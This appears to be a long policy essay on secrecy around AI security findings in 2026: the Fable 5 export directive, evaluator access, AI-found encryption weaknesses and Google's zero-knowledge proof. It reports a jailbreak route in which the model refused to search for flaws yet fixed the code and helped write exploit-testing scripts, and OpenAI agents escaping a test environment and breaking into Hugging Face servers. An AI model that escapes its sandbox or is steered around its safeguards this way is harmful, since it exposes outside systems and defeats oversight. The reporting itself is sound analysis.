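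Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw a model anyway. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a few organizations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the British institute and others had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

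The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) explained that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Fable and to find fault with it.

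The public could not read Amazon's report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She said the researchers had given several models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to look for security problems but repaired the code. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

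Moussouris's opinion deserved attention because she had helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sat on an advisory committee of the department she was criticizing. She also told *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her and controlled her access to the report. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so the company could have guessed her opinion of new controls.

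From what she had been able to read, Moussouris could judge whether the report described something dangerous, but not whether officials had other evidence. Anthropic at first said only that it believed this report was the basis for the directive.

Even people who had read it described its contents differently. Moussouris wrote of scripts that test repairs, while Anthropic wrote that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both may have meant the same thing, because a good way to test a repair is to see whether the attack still works. A file that a security engineer would find routine could reasonably have alarmed an official.

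In its best argument, Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. However, no one could repeat the comparison without Amazon's report.

Moussouris also wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. It seems that Anthropic could block the behavior, but that doing so made the model less useful, as Moussouris had warned.

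Other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the report. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI published nothing that would let readers check this, whereas in 2024 the public could compare a company's announcement with the testers' own report.

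The missing report might have shown whether the government's own testers supported the withdrawal. That would have been especially useful because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the directive. In an August letter, members of the US Senate (2026) criticized the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and said that its recent actions on access to AI models had raised serious concerns about process and transparency.

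### Why the public reports stopped

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the June order, which would at least partly explain the center's silence. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about such reports on June 26.

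The pause continued well beyond the summer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the center, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials or the AI industry would influence the center's findings, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

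The center had also lost two directors in a few months. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureWorld reports that he was out after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. The second, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. The director of NIST then ran the center too.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the center's findings. But without publications, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had.

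Some of the center's decisions not to publish are hard to justify as protection against misuse. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department in August why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Nobody could use that information to build a weapon, and anyone can question those models directly.

The White House also kept its new testing procedure secret. Forlini (2026) reported on August 4, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that only a select group of companies would know the details. Officials finalized the procedure that month but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

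The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus (2026) found very little in them. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

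Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a company could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn what worries the government. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the procedure, such as who makes the decision, how long testing takes and what happens to a model that does badly. Homeland Security's rules for reviewing its biodefense projects were public in that much detail by 2009, although the projects were not.

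### Private evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

AI companies also let private groups test their models. One of the best known is METR, a California nonprofit that measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. Private testers can't use classified information, so they can't do what the NNSA did. They also have no legal right to see a model, and the company sets the terms for what they learn and may publish.

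METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how a company can give a reviewer sensitive information in exchange for the right to approve the reviewer's report. METR had four weeks with the model before release, saw some of its written reasoning and got answers to a list of questions about how OpenAI had trained it. Because some of this information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could allow for the possibility that OpenAI had removed something, and said that the condition had not applied to any other report on its website. Two months later METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. METR published both its agreement with the main conclusion and its criticisms of the reasoning.

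In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about an employee's contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

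OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not describe the violations. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

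Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still give it something company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what Korbak sent METR, what OpenAI had authorized him to send, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. OpenAI has published none of this.

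The firings could affect METR's work whoever is right. An outside evaluator often doesn't know which documents exist or which experiment went badly, and depends on employees to tell it where to look. The three researchers feared that what OpenAI said about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, METR could learn less from OpenAI even under the same contract.

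### Compulsory access and models kept for internal use

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model without the company's consent. It can do so when the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company obeys the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it.

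This makes the Commission's position much stronger than the British institute's, but a company can still put a model on the market without waiting for an evaluation. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so compulsory access doesn't guarantee a detailed public report.

Testing tied to release can miss models that companies use only internally. The American order counts its 30 days back from when a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, and a model that never leaves the company has no such date. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market and exempts research and testing before models reach that market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether this exclusion covers a model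 that helps design the company's next product.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so keeping the model inside the company did not protect people outside it. Models used internally may also produce dangerous knowledge, such as the encryption weaknesses that AI companies disclosed to the government in 2026. Companies have let CAISI test some models that remain unreleased, but they can choose to withhold others.

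California has made a modest start on this problem. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest AI developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The companies write the assessments themselves, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

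## The encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported in secret in 2026

In November and December 2026 the public learned of two separate sets of AI-assisted discoveries about encryption. Anthropic published the first with full proofs. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the second privately to the US government, and their reports led to the warning of December 2. Outsiders could work through the mathematics of the first, but for the second they had only the word of the companies and governments that knew the details.

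Both concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets anyone check who signed a file. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and apparently very hard to solve. Most current systems rely on RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both kinds of problem, so NIST has chosen "post-quantum" replacements. The main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker has to find a grid point close to a given location, which is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds.

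### The lattice papers and the review group

On November 16 Anthropic shared new results about lattices with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body not yet publicly known. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, counted 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. An Anthropic employee announced the group but said it was independent of the company. The group did not explain on its website how it chose cases or would publish findings.

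On November 30, Anthropic published its papers with machine-checked proofs, and the group released its verdict. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result was a quantum attack on "structured" lattices. These lattices have a repeating pattern that keeps keys short and calculations fast but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

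Under the new attack, designers gain much less security than expected from making the lattice bigger, because the attacker's work grows more slowly with the lattice's size, *n*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 1,024. If the work grows exponentially, doubling *n* squares the number of steps, to 2²⁰⁰. Under the new attack, the work grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, so doubling *n* raises it only to about 2¹²¹.

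At the sizes used in practice, though, the new attack is far worse than the old ones. The group estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components rather than increasing *n*. The group therefore advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. It also expected the attack to improve, and recommended the highest security level each application can support, along with hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.

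Readers could check much of this. Every step of a machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program that anyone can rerun verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the English summary, and the proof doesn't establish what resources the attack would require. The group estimated those with help from AI models, but other cryptographers had the papers and could make their own estimates.

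They could not check Anthropic's report that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. An unsuccessful search is reassuring only if the searchers tried hard. The group seems to have recognized this, since it asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.

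Some of its members had a two-week head start, but the evidence came out with their verdict, so the public never had to take it on trust. These members also knew that other experts would soon be able to catch their mistakes. The H5N1 board's members had no such check while the flu papers were secret.

### What officials and companies disclosed about the second discovery

The US agencies that saw no "immediate and widespread threat" on December 2 made that assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", according to the NSA's copy of their statement. The agencies did not mention any outside reviewer in the statement.

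On the same day, the NSA sent a more urgent message to the operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

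The two statements are compatible. The NSA noted that adversaries already record encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If an attack becomes practical in ten years, it will expose a military secret that must be kept for twenty-five, but probably not a working bank password, because the customer will have changed it. The agencies didn't explain this difference to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

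The agencies also did not make clear at first whether they were talking about the lattice papers. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery "valid" and said it concerned other algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and his agency left its timetable for upgrades unchanged. Martin does not report whether British mathematicians had repeated the work, so it is unclear whether Whitehouse was giving an independent assessment or passing on an American one.

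NIST (2026) announced the same day that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian pointed out that this statement seems to refer only to the published lattice work. A hurried reader could easily have thought it covered the secret discoveries too.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

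They also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This plan is better evidence than another assurance, because moving early is expensive and disruptive. But it doesn't show how bad the weaknesses are, since a cautious company might do the same for a moderate risk. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

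All these statements came from the discoverers or from governments that the discoverers had told, directly or through an ally. As with the agencies' agreement on COVID-19, the agreement among these statements is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Guessing the algorithm from the advice

Outsiders used the NSA's technical guidance to try to infer which algorithms were affected, but their inference is not an official finding. The NSA told operators to look for methods missing from its approved lists. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large curves. Such curves include P-256, a smaller one that websites use widely.

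Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, noticed that the examples also pointed to other curves of about 256 bits but did not single out RSA. He inferred that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier also thought the guidance implied a weakness in elliptic curves. He later said that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", but that he did not know the details.

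The guidance is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, so an instruction to remove unapproved methods would have excluded it with or without a new discovery. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Valsorda also observed that the NSA now accepted a widely available hybrid that it had advised against. This suggests the agency was in a hurry, but it does not show which algorithm worried the agency.

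According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Yet the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap in its guidance. Prince may have known something that Valsorda did not, or he may simply have been giving cautious advice. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The best public guess is still a weakness in 256-bit curves, but it rests mainly on Schneier's one anonymous source, along with some ambiguous hints.

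Even if the guess is right, the public record leaves out the most important number, which is how many steps the attack takes. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published general attack on P-256 using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method needed only 2¹⁰⁰, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. If it needed 2⁸⁰, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Cryptographers would call the algorithm broken in either case.

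The guidance may therefore have created an attention hazard. Anyone looking for the attack now has a good idea where to start, but defenders such as banks still don't know how urgently to replace their elliptic curves.

### The reported rules for AI research on encryption

The NSA was considering broad restrictions on this kind of research, according to two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters story, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They described three proposals:

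- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

The sources also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

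The first look has a precedent in a voluntary NSA scheme from the early 1980s, in which cryptographers could send the agency their papers for review before publication. A compulsory version would give the agency much more power, because the reviewer could also end up controlling who reads the result. Clearances would also cause difficulty for companies that employ foreign experts. One source said some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work once it was classified. The legal basis is also unclear, given the limits of the executive order on classification.

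OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported government control, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it gets to choose "who sees what when". But in a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account, but VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration without saying which agency made it, so companies may have received a request that did not formally come from the NSA. The companies have publicly confirmed the narrower point that they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping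 develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Nobody has published the request itself or the proposed rules.

### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

The NSA reads foreign communications by breaking their encryption, and it also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. A newly discovered weakness helps it spy only while other countries keep using the weak encryption method. If the NSA discloses the weakness to everyone, the US government becomes safer, but so do the governments the NSA spies on.

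The combination has an advantage, because people who attack encryption are best able to judge an attack on it. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But the combination also gives outsiders reason to doubt the NSA's advice, and the agency has misled them before.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had subverted a NIST standard called Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew a hidden relationship between them could predict later output from a short stretch of it. Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out in 2007 that such a back door was possible, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that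 the disclosure made some governments and companies more eager to develop their own standards.

The NSA has also disclosed weaknesses it could have exploited. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates. The December 2026 advice is closer to that case than to Dual_EC_DRBG. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit weak encryption would have little reason to tell the world to replace it quickly, so the basic warning is credible.

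It's less clear when the NSA first knew about the weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the agency's mathematicians found them before the AI companies did, which is possible if the weaknesses have always existed. The NSA's decision to drop P-256 in 2015 is consistent with that, but also with ordinary caution about a smaller curve. Only people with access to classified information can answer the question.

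### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

US agencies are supposed to settle this conflict between spying and security through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, when Joyce was its cybersecurity coordinator. It works in four main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
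2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five business days to declare an interest.
3. Those agencies try to agree on whether to disclose the flaw or keep it. If they can't, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies votes.
4. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether anyone can fix it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and also considers the effects on business and foreign relations. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision each year.

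Keeping a flaw secret can cause harm. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in April 2017. A month later, attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations. The public can't judge whether the board has done better since then. A report that Senator Ron Wyden released in 2025 shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, but it doesn't include the number kept secret.

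The charter also allows options between publication and silence, such as distributing protective advice without describing the flaw or telling allies at a classified level. The government did both with the AI companies' discoveries, although no one has publicly confirmed that the board considered them. The board may not have, because the charter makes exceptions for flaws that the government receives under confidentiality agreements with private partners.

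The process also suits software bugs better than mathematical weaknesses. A company can fix a bug and send out an update, often within weeks. If an elliptic curve is weak, thousands of organizations have to replace it, and no single company can do that. Soghoian thinks the process's "scales are tilted". The NSA's control of the secretariat is a fair reason for concern, though the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has a seat on the board.

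### How long should the details stay secret?

The best reason for delay is that defenders need time to replace their encryption. A June 2026 order from President Trump gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else.

Goldwasser (2026) accepts part of this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports holding back discoveries while people assess them and prepare defenses, but opposes slowing the research itself. She thinks cryptography became trustworthy because generations of researchers attacked it in the open. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. This is a reason for some caution about her assurance that the foundations of cryptography are sound, but it matters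 less for her distinction between delaying publication and stopping research.

Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. He argues that NIST should speak for the government because much of the cryptographic community distrusts the NSA. He also told Reuters that foreign companies would continue research that Americans could not do, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

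Rivals may find the same attack well before those deadlines, so it would be unwise to count on the secret lasting until 2030. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A rival with an equally capable model would still have to look in the right place and use the computing power, so finding the attack may take longer than 90 days. But Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third group could too, although they have not disclosed whether they found the same ones.

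Keeping the method of attack secret for a few months still seems justified. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that many people will get the rest through automatic updates. Refusing to name the algorithms is harder to justify, because many experts have already made the same guess from the guidance. Officials could name them and say roughly how much computing power the attack needs without explaining how it works. A group like the one that assessed the lattice papers could confirm the estimate, or the companies could use a zero-knowledge proof, as Google has done for a quantum attack.

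The reported pause in research is the hardest part to defend. The NSA's advice initially surprised Schneier because the post-quantum methods are newer and less studied than the ones they replace, and so might be more vulnerable to AI. The review group wanted AI companies to help test those methods. If the pause also covers this testing, banks and governments will be switching to lattice-based encryption while the American companies best equipped to find its flaws are no longer looking for them.

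## Proving a claim without revealing the secret

The companies and governments behind the encryption warning of December 2026 asked the public to take their word for it. The holder of a secret can sometimes offer stronger evidence by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the mid-1980s, and Google used it in March 2026 to support a claim about breaking encryption.

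### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is color-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. He then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, Anna could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ in some way Anna can see, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

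Ben can be confident only if Anna can't predict his choices. The game tests only whether the balls look different to her, so it gives him good evidence of that but none that the difference is one of color.

Software can now produce such proofs for the results of ordinary computer programs, without the prover and the checker having to exchange messages. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a program that adds two private numbers and prints the total. A user who enters 2 and 3 can publish the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the user entered 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

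### What Google proved

Google's claim concerned secp256k1, the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer could work out a private key with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable quantum bit built from many unreliable physical ones. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. The fastest earlier design needed more than twice as many logical qubits and about 200 million Toffoli gates. Google's team also thought fewer than half a million physical qubits would be enough, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate.

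The team had published its previous attacks in full. This time it withheld the circuit, the exact list of operations, because it feared an adversary would use it. But the team also worried about publishing its estimate alone. Cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so an alarming estimate that nobody could check might do damage even if it were wrong. Earlier researchers had suggested using zero-knowledge proofs to disclose software flaws, but according to Babbush and colleagues, they had mostly tried this on flaws that were already public.

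The hidden circuit does one part of the attack, called point addition, which combines two points on the curve to get a third. Google proved this statement about it:

- Google has a circuit that matches a published digital fingerprint.
- The circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates (averaged over the tests) and 17 million operations in total.
- It adds points correctly for all 9,024 test inputs, which a program derives from the circuit itself.

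Google proved a similar statement about a second circuit, with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

Getting from one point addition to the whole attack takes only published methods. The attack performs 28 additions, each of which also needs about 200,000 gates to look up a point in a table:

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million gates

The lookups need 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both numbers fit within the limits that Google announced.

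An ordinary computer can't normally simulate more than a thousand qubits. Google avoided the problem by using only operations that turn one definite string of bits into another, apart from a sign that is easy to track. A conventional program can therefore run the circuit on one input at a time. Google's checking program did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's fingerprint, so that Google could not substitute a different circuit later.
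2. It scrambled the circuit's own data to generate the test inputs.
3. It ran the circuit on each input and compared the result with the right answer.
4. It counted the qubits and gates, and stopped with an error if they exceeded the limits.

Google then published the program with a proof that the program had run to the end on some circuit. Ben chose the tests in the game with the balls, but nobody outside Google was present to choose them here, so the program derives them from the circuit. Changing even one instruction in the circuit would produce an entirely different set of tests, so Google could not easily design a circuit that worked only on its own tests.

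### What 9,024 correct answers show

If a circuit gives wrong answers on a fraction *e* of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent tests is (1 − *e*)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.01% | About 4 in 10 |

The tests are therefore overwhelming evidence that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time, which is all Google claimed, but poor evidence that it is right 99.99% of the time. An accuracy of 99% is enough for an attacker, who can recognize a wrong key and run the attack again. On a rough model that adds up the errors of all 28 additions, a 1% error rate in each would spoil at most 28% of attempts.

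The figures in the table assume that the prover tries only once. But a prover can get a new set of tests by adding instructions that don't change what the circuit computes, such as flipping a bit twice. If the circuit is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, about 8,000 tries should produce a set of tests that it passes. At a few seconds per try, one computer could do this in a day, and the prover would publish only the successful try. Even a trillion tries would hide an error rate of only about 0.3%, so retrying undermines claims much stronger than 99% but not the 99% claim itself.

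*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a public contest to design more efficient point-addition circuits, which used the same kind of test. Many entrants took shortcuts in the arithmetic that caused errors, then searched for a set of test inputs that avoided those errors. About half of the accepted changes that the organizers audited involved some of this searching. The best circuit in late July passed all its tests, but a close variant with no detectable difference in error rate failed on 0.19% of 100,000 random inputs. A circuit with that error rate would pass a fresh set of 9,024 tests about once in 30 million tries.

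Nothing suggests that Google did the same, and its claim allowed for the possibility. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same Google researchers, mixed a secret number into the choice of tests for a later contest, so entrants could no longer tell in advance which inputs a change would produce. They also calculated that a circuit would have to pass 102,400 tests to show an error rate below 0.1% with the same certainty. A secret number works well in a contest, where an organizer can keep it from the entrants. But when a company proves something about its own secret, someone else would have to hold the number, and the public would again depend on a trusted intermediary.

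### The forged proof

In April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. It passed Google's verification with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which should be impossible because point addition requires them. Keegan Ryan, who led the work, had found mistakes in the checking program rather than a better quantum attack.

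To save time, the program did not check that every instruction in the circuit was valid. Ryan used invalid instruction codes that made it skip the line that counts Toffoli gates but still carry out the operation. His circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. The program also let the same qubit serve as both the input and output of a gate, so Ryan could erase qubits at will, which a real quantum computer can't do because its operations must be reversible. He still needed considerable skill to fit the arithmetic into fewer qubits than Google did.

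Google repaired the program in mid-April, and Trail of Bits said the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. But for those two weeks, a reader could not tell whether the original proof came from a remarkable circuit or a clever misuse of the program. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had finished without an error, but the program did not check everything readers assumed it did.

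Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write them. That is true, but outsiders can inspect published code. Because Google had published the checking program, a stranger could find the mistakes in two weeks, while the outsiders who doubted the secret botulinum toxin needed more than two years.

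Google's proof also relies on elliptic curves itself. As Babbush and colleagues acknowledged, someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

### How long the secret lasted

On June 1, 2026, Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the more efficient method of point addition, announced that André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, had matched it. The circuit published in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to 10% fewer gates.

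Sources disagree about how long this took. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, said it took "almost exactly two months", and Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counted 63 days. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, wrote that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Two months is the better figure because Gidney knew the hidden circuit and called Schrottenloher the first to match it. Bischoff may have been thinking of a Chinese paper on a related method that appeared within days of Google's.

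Schrottenloher found the main idea in Google's own earlier work. The most resource-intensive part of point addition is division, which circuits carry out with a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors. This version repeatedly subtracts, halves and swaps two numbers. A quantum circuit has to be able to undo every step, so earlier designs carried a lot of extra data. Schrottenloher's circuit keeps a compact record of which steps it took, then replays the record to get the answer. Gidney's team had described this trick in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney wrote that the team "knew that all anyone had to do" was read the earlier papers and make the connection.

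The contest had opened two days earlier and used Google's published test program to score entries. More than 100 people entered, most without a background in quantum computing, and had AI coding agents search for savings. None had submitted a circuit based on the trick before Schrottenloher's paper, though they had barely started. They adopted it soon afterwards. By July 26, the best entry's product of qubits and gates was less than half of Google's. That entry solved a slightly easier problem, so the table gives the version that Long and colleagues adapted for the full attack.

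| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
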